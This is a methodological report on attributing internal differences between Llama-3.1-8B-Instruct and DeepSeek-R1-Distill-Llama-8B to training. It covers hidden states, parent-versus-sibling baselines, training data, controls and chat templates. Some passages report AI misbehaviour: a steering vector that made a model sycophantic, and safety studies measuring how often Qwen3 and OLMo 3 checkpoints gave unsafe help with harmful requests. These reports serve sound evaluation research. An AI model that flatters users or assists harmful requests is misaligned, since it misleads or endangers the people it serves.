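# Comparing an instruction-tuned model with its reasoning-distilled counterpart: how to attribute internal differences to training

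## What is being compared, and what a shared architecture holds fixed

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are openly released language models with about eight billion parameters each. Meta trained the first to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and DeepSeek trained the second to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They have the same architecture (the same layout of layers, widths and attention heads) but different weights, which are the numbers that fill this layout. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

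The pair is convenient for studying what reasoning training does inside a model. A researcher can give both checkpoints the same problems, compare the vectors each computes while answering, and ask whether reasoning training caused any differences. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared this pair on questions that tend to provoke cognitive biases. This work is part of model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the phrase, by analogy with the "diffs" that programmers review when software changes.

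### Hidden states and the stages of training

Both models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the results of two computations to every vector, one that draws on the vectors of earlier tokens and one that uses only the vector itself. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again.

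A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, write it as $h_i^l(s)$, for layer $l$ and token position $i$ in the input $s$. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a relative of the Llama model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, the same as Qwen2.5-7B. A 1,000-token answer therefore produces 28,000 hidden states, or about 100 million numbers.

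Researchers use probes and steering to interpret hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about the property, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $v$ is a chosen vector and $\alpha$ is its strength, and check whether the output changes as they vary $\alpha$.

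In pretraining, a model with random initial weights learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, roughly 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B according to *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026). The resulting pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Meta used both methods to make its instruct model, with rewards based on human preferences.

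DeepSeek used RL to build R1, the large reasoning model from which the smaller one was distilled. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, it first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules scored them for a correct result and the required format. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made the above-average answers more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, DeepSeek added rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a second round of RL, mostly to make the reasoning readable and the model more generally useful.

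DeepSeek used none of this RL on the 8B model. It made the model by reasoning distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a stronger teacher model, here R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between R1 and the models distilled from it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that RL-trained and distilled models learn fundamentally different things, so a finding about one kind is weak evidence about the other.

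### Two meanings of "base"

These papers use the word "base" in different ways. Du and colleagues use it for the pretrained model, as do Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) for Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. But Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, use "Base Models" for instruct checkpoints, which they also describe as "pre-distillation". DeepSeek's list of its distilled models includes both kinds in its "base model" column, with the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B in one row and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in another. There, the term means whatever checkpoint the fine-tuning started from.

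In this report, the *pretrained model* is the checkpoint before any post-training, and the *instruct model* is a checkpoint with instruction tuning but no training on long reasoning traces. A model's *parent* is the checkpoint from which its fine-tuning started. Two checkpoints fine-tuned separately from the same parent are *siblings*.

Mistaking a sibling model for a parent can change what a result means. Hu and colleagues measured how closely the length of a model's reasoning tracks the time people need for the same problems. The average correlation was 0.34 for the distilled models and 0.53 for the instruct models, and they concluded that distillation had lowered the distilled models below their own earlier level. However, DeepSeek started from the pretrained model when it trained the distilled 8B Llama, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a sibling of the distilled model rather than an earlier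 version of it. For that pair, the comparison shows that two siblings differ but leaves open whether distillation lowered the correlation.

### Why ancestry matters more than architecture

Because the two models share an architecture, they have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length. A researcher can therefore compare layer 15 of one with layer 15 of the other, and subtract one model's hidden states from the other's. Comparisons between models with different architectures are much harder to interpret. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), for instance, compares Qwen3-0.6B as a reasoning model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a non-reasoning one. These two models also differ in developer, pretraining data and size (by more than a factor of ten), and any of these could account for a difference in their hidden states.

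A shared architecture lets us subtract one model's vector from the other's, but the result is meaningful only if a given dimension, say dimension 17, stands for the same thing in both models. The architecture does not ensure this. *Convergent Learning* (2015) explains that shuffling the units within a layer of a trained network, and rearranging the outgoing weights to match, gives an equivalent network. Nothing therefore makes two training runs from different random starts order their units the same way.

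The argument carries over to transformers, and the algebra is short. Let $h$ be a hidden state, written as a row, and let $W$ be a weight matrix that takes it as input, with output $hW^\top$. Choose a matrix $G$ that reorders the dimensions and flips the sign of some of them, so that $GG^\top = I$. Now replace $h$ by $hG$ and $W$ by $WG$:

$$(hG)(WG)^\top = hGG^\top W^\top = hW^\top.$$

Nearly all the coordinates of a Llama or Qwen model's hidden states can be reordered or flipped in sign without changing the model's output, provided that every weight matrix that touches the hidden state, and the normalisation's scaling factors, are changed to match. The normalisation allows this because it divides each hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which neither reordering nor sign flips alter. *QuaRot* (2024) shows that even an arbitrary rotation works once the scaling factors have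 been merged into the neighbouring weights. The raw distance between hidden states could therefore be large for two models that compute the same function.

A common ancestor largely removes this problem. Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights in small steps, so whatever dimension 17 represented in the parent mostly stays in dimension 17. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) tested this by running pairs of models on the same text, matching their dimensions by how strongly the activations correlate, and counting how many dimensions were matched to the one with the same number. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

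| Compared with | Relation | Share of dimensions paired with their own number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | parent | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | close relative | 0.915 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | earlier generation, separate pretraining | 0.002 |

Qwen2-1.5B has hidden states of the same width, but equal width does not make them directly comparable. When Sweeney used one generation's hidden states to predict the other's, dimension by dimension, the fit on new text was worse than predicting the average ($R^2 = -0.971$). A fitted linear map that could mix dimensions reached $R^2 = 0.467$. The hidden states of the two generations evidently have a good deal in common, but in different coordinates.

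Another of his experiments shows this without correlations. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different classification tasks and averaged their weights. The averaged model still sorted news articles into topics with 91% accuracy. He then relabelled the dimensions of one copy, in the way that doesn't change its behaviour, and averaged the weights again. Accuracy fell to 27%, about what guessing among four topics would give.

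This is a single-author preprint from a small company, and it does not include the 8B Llama pair. The closest case in it is Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version, where every dimension kept its index. It seems reasonable to expect the same of the 8B pair. A dimension's values can still change when its index does not, and the researcher wants to measure any such change.

Nothing aligns the internal coordinates of models from different families. In *CogBias* (2026), probes for cognitive bias that had perfect accuracy within a model fell to 49.7%, about chance, when researchers moved them between a Llama and a Qwen model. Transfer can work if researchers first learn a mapping between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes training a network on 100 million pairs of hidden states from a Llama and a Qwen model, after which a vector that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct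 sycophantic had the same effect on the Qwen model. Some similarity measures also allow comparisons between unrelated models because they ignore rotations. The main advantage of a matched pair is that researchers can compare the two models without first learning a mapping.

### What a matched pair leaves free

The two models share an architecture and ancestry, but their developers post-trained them very differently, most obviously in the data they used. Meta used instructions, answers and human preferences, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1. If DeepSeek's samples contain more mathematics than Meta's data, a difference in how the two models represent equations could come from the subject matter and have little to do with reasoning.

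The choice of teacher can also affect the student. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The student trained on R1's traces picked up R1's tendency to branch, and was 12% more likely to move directly from one proposal to another. Results from models distilled from R1 may therefore reflect R1's reasoning style rather than reasoning distillation in general.

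More training updates, or larger ones, can also move a model further from its parent, whatever the text is about. DeepSeek went through its samples two to three times in batches of 64, which is between 25,000 and 37,500 updates if every batch was full. It set the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each model.

The models' chat templates, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, also differ. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), the prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B uses DeepSeek's own markers and ends with a tag that opens the reasoning section. The same question therefore becomes a different sequence of tokens in each model's native template, and different tokens give different hidden states even in the same model.

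Finally, an instruct model may already have had reasoning training. The OLMo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, has an "Instruct" and a "Think" branch, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that training of the 7B Instruct branch started from the supervised Think checkpoint. The 7B Instruct model therefore can't serve as a baseline without reasoning training.

### Three claims of different strength

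Papers in this area make three similar-sounding claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the two models differ. A careful measurement is enough to establish this if the difference exceeds the noise floor, which is the difference the same measurement shows between models that do not differ in the training under study.

A stronger claim is that reasoning distillation caused the difference. If sibling models differ on identical input tokens, some part of their post-training must be responsible, because they started from the same weights. But this doesn't show that the distilled model is the one that moved away from the pretrained model. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained, instruct and distilled models, with the same dataset, prompt format and decoding method, and wrote that this isolates "differences arising from training regimes". They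 trained probes to recognise the moment just before the final answer, using hidden states from layer 0, the start of the network. Accuracy was above 0.99 for the distilled model, 0.93 for the pretrained model and 0.80 for the instruct model. About two thirds of the 0.19 gap between the distilled and instruct models therefore arose because the instruct model had fallen below the pretrained one. Without the pretrained score, the whole gap could be mistaken for a gain from reasoning training. Even the remaining third is hard to interpret, since each model wrote its own solutions and a hidden state that early reflects little beyond the current token.

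The strongest claim is that the reasoning content of the training caused the difference, rather than its length, format, subject matter or amount. Hu and colleagues base this claim on matched pairs. They chose instruct models for comparison so that any divergence would be "attributable to the internalization of *Chain-of-Thought patterns*" and not to general instruction-following. They are right to worry about instruction-following, but their baseline controls only for that. A direct test would train the same parent model, for the same number of updates, on text of the same length and layout but without the reasoning.

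Format is a particularly likely confound, because distilled models write in a recognisable way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with perfect accuracy. Each type of problem came from a different dataset, and accuracy dropped to chance once the researchers removed the differences in format. The study covered only one model, but a probe that distinguishes "reasoning" hidden states from ordinary ones across two models could also be detecting format.

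Some papers claim only what their comparison supports. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 34.5% of responses from the supervised Think checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and in 1.0% from its Instruct counterpart, but cautions that the comparison does not isolate the causal effect of any single training stage. Liu and Sreedhar conclude that, in the Llama pair, one kind of steering vector that controls the instruct model can fail to give comparable control over the distilled model, even where a probe still detects the bias. They leave open whether other steering methods would work.

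## Choosing the pair and tracing how each model was trained

To attribute a difference to reasoning distillation, a researcher needs to know which checkpoint the distillation started from and what text the developer trained it on. DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists the parent and starting learning rate of each. The last column of the table shows how each model relates to the instruct model from the same line.

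| Distilled model | Parent | Starting learning rate | Relation to the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | sibling |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | sibling |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | sibling |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | sibling |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | sibling |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | child |

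The rest of the training was the same for all six models, with two to three passes over 804,745 samples, a limit of 32,768 tokens per sample, and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value.

Only the distilled 70B model was trained from an instruct model, so its pair is the only one of the six that compares a model before and after distillation. It is also the most expensive pair to run.

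The two smaller distilled Qwen models come from Qwen2.5-Math, a line specialised for mathematics, and the two larger ones come from the general Qwen2.5 models. The distilled 7B model therefore shares its base model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and is less closely related to the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The choice of parent model also matters when comparing distilled models with each other. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models can give an answer before writing it out. They cut each reasoning trace short, asked for the answer, and gave less weight to correct answers that already appeared in the visible text. On English school mathematics, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.44 to 0.53, and they concluded that the ability grows with model size. They describe the parents only as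 "based on the Qwen2.5 family", but the 7B model's parent is a mathematics model and the 14B model's is a general one, so the increase between those two alone can't show that size was the cause. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the score also rises between 14B and 32B, whose parents are both general models.

### What DeepSeek trained the models on

Most of the training text was mathematics and code. The token shares below follow from the sample counts and average lengths that DeepSeek reports.

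| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3,819 | 3% | 2% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

The general samples include creative writing, factual questions, translation and role-play. DeepSeek took some of them from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, its chat model without long reasoning. The distilled models therefore learned to chat and to reason in the same training run, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

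For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. These filters gave the traces a fairly uniform layout, which increases the risk that a probe detects format.

Calling R1 the teacher is also a simplification, because the reasoning samples came from an intermediate checkpoint, after the first round of RL. DeepSeek used the same dataset to train the distilled models and to fine-tune V3's pretrained model into the final R1, but only R1 had a second round of RL afterwards. Hu and colleagues checked whether the distilled models write at length on the same problems as R1, and found an average correlation of just 0.32. They interpreted this as a failure to learn how the teacher allocates effort. But part of the mismatch could come from R1's second round of RL,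 which took place after the reasoning samples were generated.

### Conflicting accounts of the parent

DeepSeek's model card for R1 lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model of the distilled 8B Llama, as does the paper. But NVIDIA's download page for the same model, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists "Llama3.1-8B-Instruct" in its base-model field, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. The page also describes the model as built on the "Llama3.1-8B-Instruct architecture", but this is harmless because the pretrained and instruct models share an architecture. NVIDIA notes on the same page that it did not develop the model, so researchers should trust DeepSeek's account. A researcher who relied on NVIDIA's page would wrongly conclude that the distilled model was trained from the instruct model, when both were trained from Llama-3.1-8B.

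A model's name can also be misleading about how it was trained. An appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* describes RL experiments on a model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The released distilled models had no RL stage, so a paper that uses this name for the released checkpoint should specify that.

Where the documents conflict or are missing, the weights themselves offer a check. Let $W_P$, $W_I$ and $W_D$ be the weights of the pretrained, instruct and distilled models, each written as one long vector. Two unrelated updates to billions of weights should be close to perpendicular. If the distilled model started from the pretrained one, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

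$$\|W_D - W_I\|^2 \approx \|W_D - W_P\|^2 + \|W_I - W_P\|^2,$$

which places the distilled model nearer to the pretrained model than to the instruct model. If it started from the instruct model, $W_P$ and $W_I$ trade places, and the instruct model is the nearer one. The approximation is rough, since real updates may share a direction, but the test needs only the published files.

In the copy of the card hosted by the model vendor Novita AI, *deepseek deepseek r1*, DeepSeek writes that it slightly changed the parents' configurations and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and asks users to run the models with its settings. A parent and its child may therefore split the same text differently, so a researcher should compare the token numbers before comparing any hidden states.

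### What a comparison between siblings measures

Let $m_P$, $m_I$ and $m_D$ be the same measurement on the pretrained, instruct and distilled models. A comparison of the siblings gives

$$m_D - m_I = \underbrace{(m_D - m_P)}_{\text{effect of distillation}} - \underbrace{(m_I - m_P)}_{\text{effect of instruction tuning}}.$$

Subtracting one sibling's score from the other's cancels out the pretrained score, leaving only the difference between the two training effects. Suppose a probe for some property scores 0.6 on the pretrained model, 0.8 on the instruct model and 0.6 on the distilled model. Instruction tuning raised the score and reasoning distillation left it unchanged, but a researcher who compares only the siblings sees a gap of 0.2 and may wrongly report that distillation removed information about the property.

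DeepSeek's large models V3, R1 and the RL-only R1-Zero, for example, all descend from the pretrained V3-Base. DeepSeek tested all four on several benchmarks, including DROP (reading comprehension), IF-Eval (following instructions about the form of an answer) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions).

| Benchmark and reasoning model | V3-Base | V3 | Reasoning model | Gap to V3 | Change from V3-Base | V3's change from V3-Base |
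|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, R1-Zero | 89.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| IF-Eval, R1 | 58.6 | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | +24.7 | +27.5 |
| C-Eval, R1 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 91.8 | +5.3 | +1.7 | −3.6 |

The DROP scores follow almost exactly the same pattern as the probe example. R1-Zero trails V3 because V3 improved while R1-Zero stayed level with its parent. On IF-Eval, R1 scores slightly below V3, although it gained nearly 25 points over the pretrained model. On C-Eval, about two thirds of R1's lead over V3 comes from a fall in V3's score. These are benchmark results for very large models trained with RL, and gaps of two or three points may be partly noise. They still show that the problem in the invented example occurs in practice, and that it can make reasoning training look worse or better than it was.

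The identity also holds for hidden states, since vectors can be subtracted, but it fails for distances. If distillation moved a hidden state by 3 units and instruction tuning moved it by 4, the siblings could be anywhere from 1 to 7 units apart, depending on the directions. They would be 4 units apart even if distillation had not moved the hidden state at all. The distance between siblings is therefore a poor measure of how much distillation changed, and it can be small even when both kinds of training made the same large changes.

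### The case for an instruct baseline

The instruct model is still a more usable baseline than the pretrained model for any measurement that relies on the model's own answers. Hu and colleagues, for example, counted the tokens that each model uses on a problem. A pretrained model may answer a question by writing more questions, so the length of its output would mean little, whereas an instruct model at least attempts the task.

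The baseline is also meant to separate chatting from reasoning, but it does so only if both models learned to chat to the same degree. Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects add up. Let $c_D$ and $c_I$ be the effects of chat training on the distilled and instruct models, and $r$ the effect of learning from reasoning traces. Then

$$m_D - m_P = c_D + r, \qquad m_I - m_P = c_I, \qquad m_D - m_I = r + (c_D - c_I).$$

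The comparison isolates $r$ only when $c_D = c_I$. We have no reason to expect this equality for the 8B Llama pair, because Meta and DeepSeek used different chat data and training methods.

Adding the pretrained model as a third point shows how far and in which direction each sibling moved, which would have revealed the mistake in the probe example. It still doesn't separate the two parts of $c_D + r$, because both came from a single DeepSeek training run. Separating them would require training another model from the same parent on the general samples alone.

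The objection to the pretrained model is also much weaker for hidden states, because a researcher can give all three models the same text and read off their hidden states without asking any of them to answer. This requires running only one more 8B model, so leaving it out seems hard to justify. Liu and Sreedhar's bias-steering experiments on the Llama pair, for example, compare two models trained separately from the same pretrained model, so a difference in how they respond to steering could come from Meta's training as easily as from DeepSeek's.

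### One model with a thinking switch

Another way to remove differences in training is to use a single model. The Qwen3 models have a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off without changing the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used this setting to test whether reasoning makes a model less safe. They sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3, took one response per request, and had another language model judge whether the final answer gave real help with the request.

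| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Increase on requests answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

The increase at 8B narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). When harmful content in the reasoning trace also counted, the rate rose at every size, by 5.2 to 13.4 points, and the increases were highly significant. This second measure is somewhat biased against thinking mode because a response with a trace has two places where harmful content can appear.

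Because both modes use the same weights, the gap must come from the switch setting and the text the model writes as a result, not from training differences. The experiment also cannot show what reasoning training did to the model, because those weights have already been through it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that its tests of Claude have this limit, since Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model, and suggests comparing R1 with V3-Base instead.

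Latif and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They list an evaluation of the safety loss "resulting from reasoning post-training" among their contributions, but they also write that their wider set of tests does not establish a universal causal effect of reasoning tuning. The second, more cautious statement is the right one for the Qwen3 results.

Researchers can use the switch to study how a reasoning trace in the context changes later hidden states, but not whether training changed how the model represents a given text. Both modes use the same weights, so their hidden states are identical up to the first token that differs, and every difference after that point reflects different input.

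The switch is most useful as a check on explanations drawn from comparing unrelated models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that three reasoning models (o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) scored about two points lower than chat models on emotional support. The paper first concluded that reasoning-mode tuning "actively degrades warm restraint", but retracted the claim after 11 comparisons with thinking switched on and off within the same model showed no effect.

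The retraction was justified, because the first comparison had confounded reasoning with the models' other differences. However, the null result rules out only an effect of the thinking mode. If reasoning training had made a model colder in both modes, switching modes would not have revealed it. The researchers now think that chat models improved between 2024 and 2026, so reasoning looks like an advantage when compared with the older ones and a disadvantage when compared with the newer ones. In the sibling formula, this would mean that the effect of chat training grew enough to change the sign of the gap, without any change in the reasoning models.

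### Releases that include each training stage

Some developers publish the checkpoints between the pretrained and final models. Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7B checkpoints from OLMo 3: the pretrained model, three stages each of the Instruct and Think branches, and five that went straight from pretraining to RL. Both branches use supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, the two benchmarks of harmful requests.

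| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, both branches became much safer than the pretrained model they came from. Unsafe answers fell by 31.4 points in the Think branch and 35.1 in the Instruct branch. The final Think model therefore gives more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench, and the gap is about 5.6 points on AILuminate. Without the pretrained score, this difference could be misread as evidence that reasoning training made the model less safe.

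Latif and colleagues describe both branches as starting from the same pretrained model, which conflicts with the account in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. If the Instruct branch did start from the supervised Think checkpoint, the fall from 8.9% to 3.0% between the two supervised checkpoints is the effect of instruction tuning on a model that had already learned to reason. The pretrained model's largest improvement, from 39.0% to 8.9%, came during the supervised training of the Think branch. This improvement can't be credited to reasoning itself, because the training data may have included examples of refusing harmful requests.

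Staged releases are valuable because a researcher can locate a change. The total effect of a branch is the sum of the changes at its stages:

$$m_{\text{RL}} - m_P = (m_{\text{SFT}} - m_P) + (m_{\text{DPO}} - m_{\text{SFT}}) + (m_{\text{RL}} - m_{\text{DPO}}).$$

Here $m_{\text{SFT}}$ is the measurement after supervised fine-tuning. The same sum works for a probe score, and it can reveal changes that cancel out by the end of training. For instance, DPO raised the unsafe rate in both OLMo branches, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

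Each term in the sum still combines a training method with a dataset. The five models trained with RL directly from the pretrained checkpoint show how much the data can matter. On SORRY-Bench, their unsafe rates were 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% on a mixture, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general tasks. These models share a parent and a broad type of training, yet their rates span 45 points, compared with a gap of 3.7 points between the final Think and Instruct models. The model trained on mathematics was safer than the pretrained model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on AILuminate (39.2% unsafe against 35.4%). These results support Latif and colleagues' statement that differences in data and objectives between the branches "preclude a reasoning-only causal inference".

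### Training a control

None of these released models isolates the effect of the reasoning content in training, so a researcher who wants to attribute a difference to that content has to train a control. A shared parent model is not enough, as two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-32B show. The one trained with RL solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 problems, and the one trained by distillation solved 72.6%. Both the data and the training method differed, so the scores show that distillation worked better here but not why.

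DeepSeek also ran an experiment that is closer to what is needed, applying RL to a distilled 7B model with and without a reward for staying in one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. Assuming the two runs were otherwise identical, only the reward can explain these differences.

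For supervised training, the equivalent is to change one part of the text. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning can cause a model to lose its explicit reasoning, contains a data recipe that others could reuse. The recipe starts with an ordinary set of instructions and answers. GPT-5-mini was given each instruction with its correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the steps leading to that answer, opening with "Okay". Each example was allowed up to two attempts. The 266 examples for which both attempts failed were kept without a trace so that the dataset stayed the same size.

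If one copy of a model trains on the original set and another on the version with traces, the two copies share a parent, instructions, answers and number of examples. This largely removes differences in subject matter, which are a serious concern for the Llama pair. But the copy with traces still trains on more tokens, and its text has a distinctive layout and opening word. The traces also differ from R1's. The teacher already had the answer and only had to justify it briefly, so its traces probably contain few of the false starts and corrections typical of R1. A result from this design would therefore apply to short explanations and might not carry over to models distilled from long traces.

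A third copy could control for length and layout. It would train on the same traces, but with each one moved to a different question in the same subject. The two datasets with traces would then contain the same words in the same format, but only the original would pair each question with its own reasoning. If a probe could separate the two copies trained on traces from the copy trained without them, but not from each other, it would be detecting the format. Swapping the traces also teaches the model that the trace is irrelevant to the answer, so a careful study would report all three copies rather than rely on a single contrast. It should also train each copy at least twice, with the examples in a different order, because the difference between two runs on the same data directly estimates the noise floor.

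Many research groups could do this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass over 50,000 traces of DeepSeek's average length (5,355 tokens) with an 8B model needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a modern data-centre GPU, that takes about nine hours on one device. DeepSeek's full run would take several hundred hours on the same assumptions. The smaller run may not reproduce everything that happened in the larger one. The control explains the released model only to the extent that the copy trained on traces shows the same internal changes, so a researcher should first check whether it does.

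The table sets out what each design holds fixed and what can still vary.

| Design | Example | What it holds fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the distilled 70B model | Starting weights | Subject, format, length and amount of the training text |
| Siblings | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the distilled 8B model | Architecture and pretraining | Everything in both post-training runs |
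| Siblings with their parent | The same pair plus Llama-3.1-8B | Architecture and pretraining, with each sibling's change measured separately | Chat and reasoning data within the distillation run |
| Thinking switch | Qwen3 with thinking on and off | All weights, including any effect of reasoning training | The setting and the text that the model writes |
| Staged release | OLMo 3 7B | Pretraining, with a checkpoint after each stage | Data and training objective at each stage |
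| Control with and without traces | The data recipe in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* | Parent, instructions, answers and number of examples | Number of tokens, layout and style of the traces |
| Control with swapped traces | Each trace moved to another question in the same subject | All of the above, plus number of tokens, layout and style | Whether the reasoning fits the question |

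## Giving both models comparable prompts and text

Even a single model produces different hidden states for different tokens, so a researcher who gives two well-chosen models different inputs may mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

### One question in two templates

The table breaks down the prompt for "What is the capital of France?" in both formats, with the special tokens described in words. The Llama column follows the example in *Llama 3.1*, Meta's prompt format guide. The other column puts the same question into DeepSeek's format.

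| Part of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Do the positions correspond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start-of-text marker | Start-of-sentence marker | Same role |
| System message | Header with the word "system", a knowledge cutoff date, today's date, "You are a helpful assistant", end-of-turn marker | None | No counterpart |
| Start of the user's turn | Header with the word "user", blank line | One user marker | Same role, different tokens |
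| Question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | Yes, token by token |
| End of the user's turn | End-of-turn marker | None | No counterpart |
| Start of the reply | Header with the word "assistant", blank line | One assistant marker | Same role, different tokens |
| Start of the reasoning | None | Opening think tag, line break | No counterpart |

The two prompts match token by token only in the question, which follows different text in each. About 35 tokens precede it in Meta's format and two in DeepSeek's. As a result, the instruct model's vector for "France" can carry information from a date and an instruction to be helpful, neither of which appears in the distilled model's prompt.

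Many studies read the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole question. In Meta's format this token is the blank line after the assistant header (*Llama 3*, a copy of an older Meta guide, notes that line breaks are part of the format). In DeepSeek's format it is the line break after the think tag. At both positions the model predicts the first token of its reply, which begins an answer in Meta's format and a reasoning trace in DeepSeek's. A probe that separates the two models may therefore be detecting the tag. Reading the question mark instead gives the same token in both models, but neither has reached the signal to reply at that point.

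The think tag also affects behaviour. FriendliAI's *Instructions to run this model in llama.cpp* shows a prompt for the distilled 8B Llama that ends at the assistant marker, without the tag. In that example, the model writes the tag itself and then reasons at length about 1 + 1. But in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the user erichartford asked the company Neural Magic to restore the tag in its copy of a distilled model, because without it the model "often skips thinking". Neural Magic replied that DeepSeek had changed its template. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* lists three updates to the 8B model's tokenizer configuration, the file that holds the template, after the first release. Two papers that both used "the default template" may therefore have used different ones, so each should state the revision.

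DeepSeek advises against system prompts for these models and recommends putting all instructions in the user's turn. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the system message as optional for Llama 3, so the simplest match is to omit it for both models. The researcher should check that the software does omit it. If the software automatically inserts the current date, the same script will produce different hidden states on different days. However, according to NVIDIA, the later R1-0528 accepts system prompts and no longer needs a forced think tag. The 8B Qwen3 model distilled from it has Qwen3-8B's architecture but R1-0528's tokenizer configuration, so that pair also has a template mismatch.

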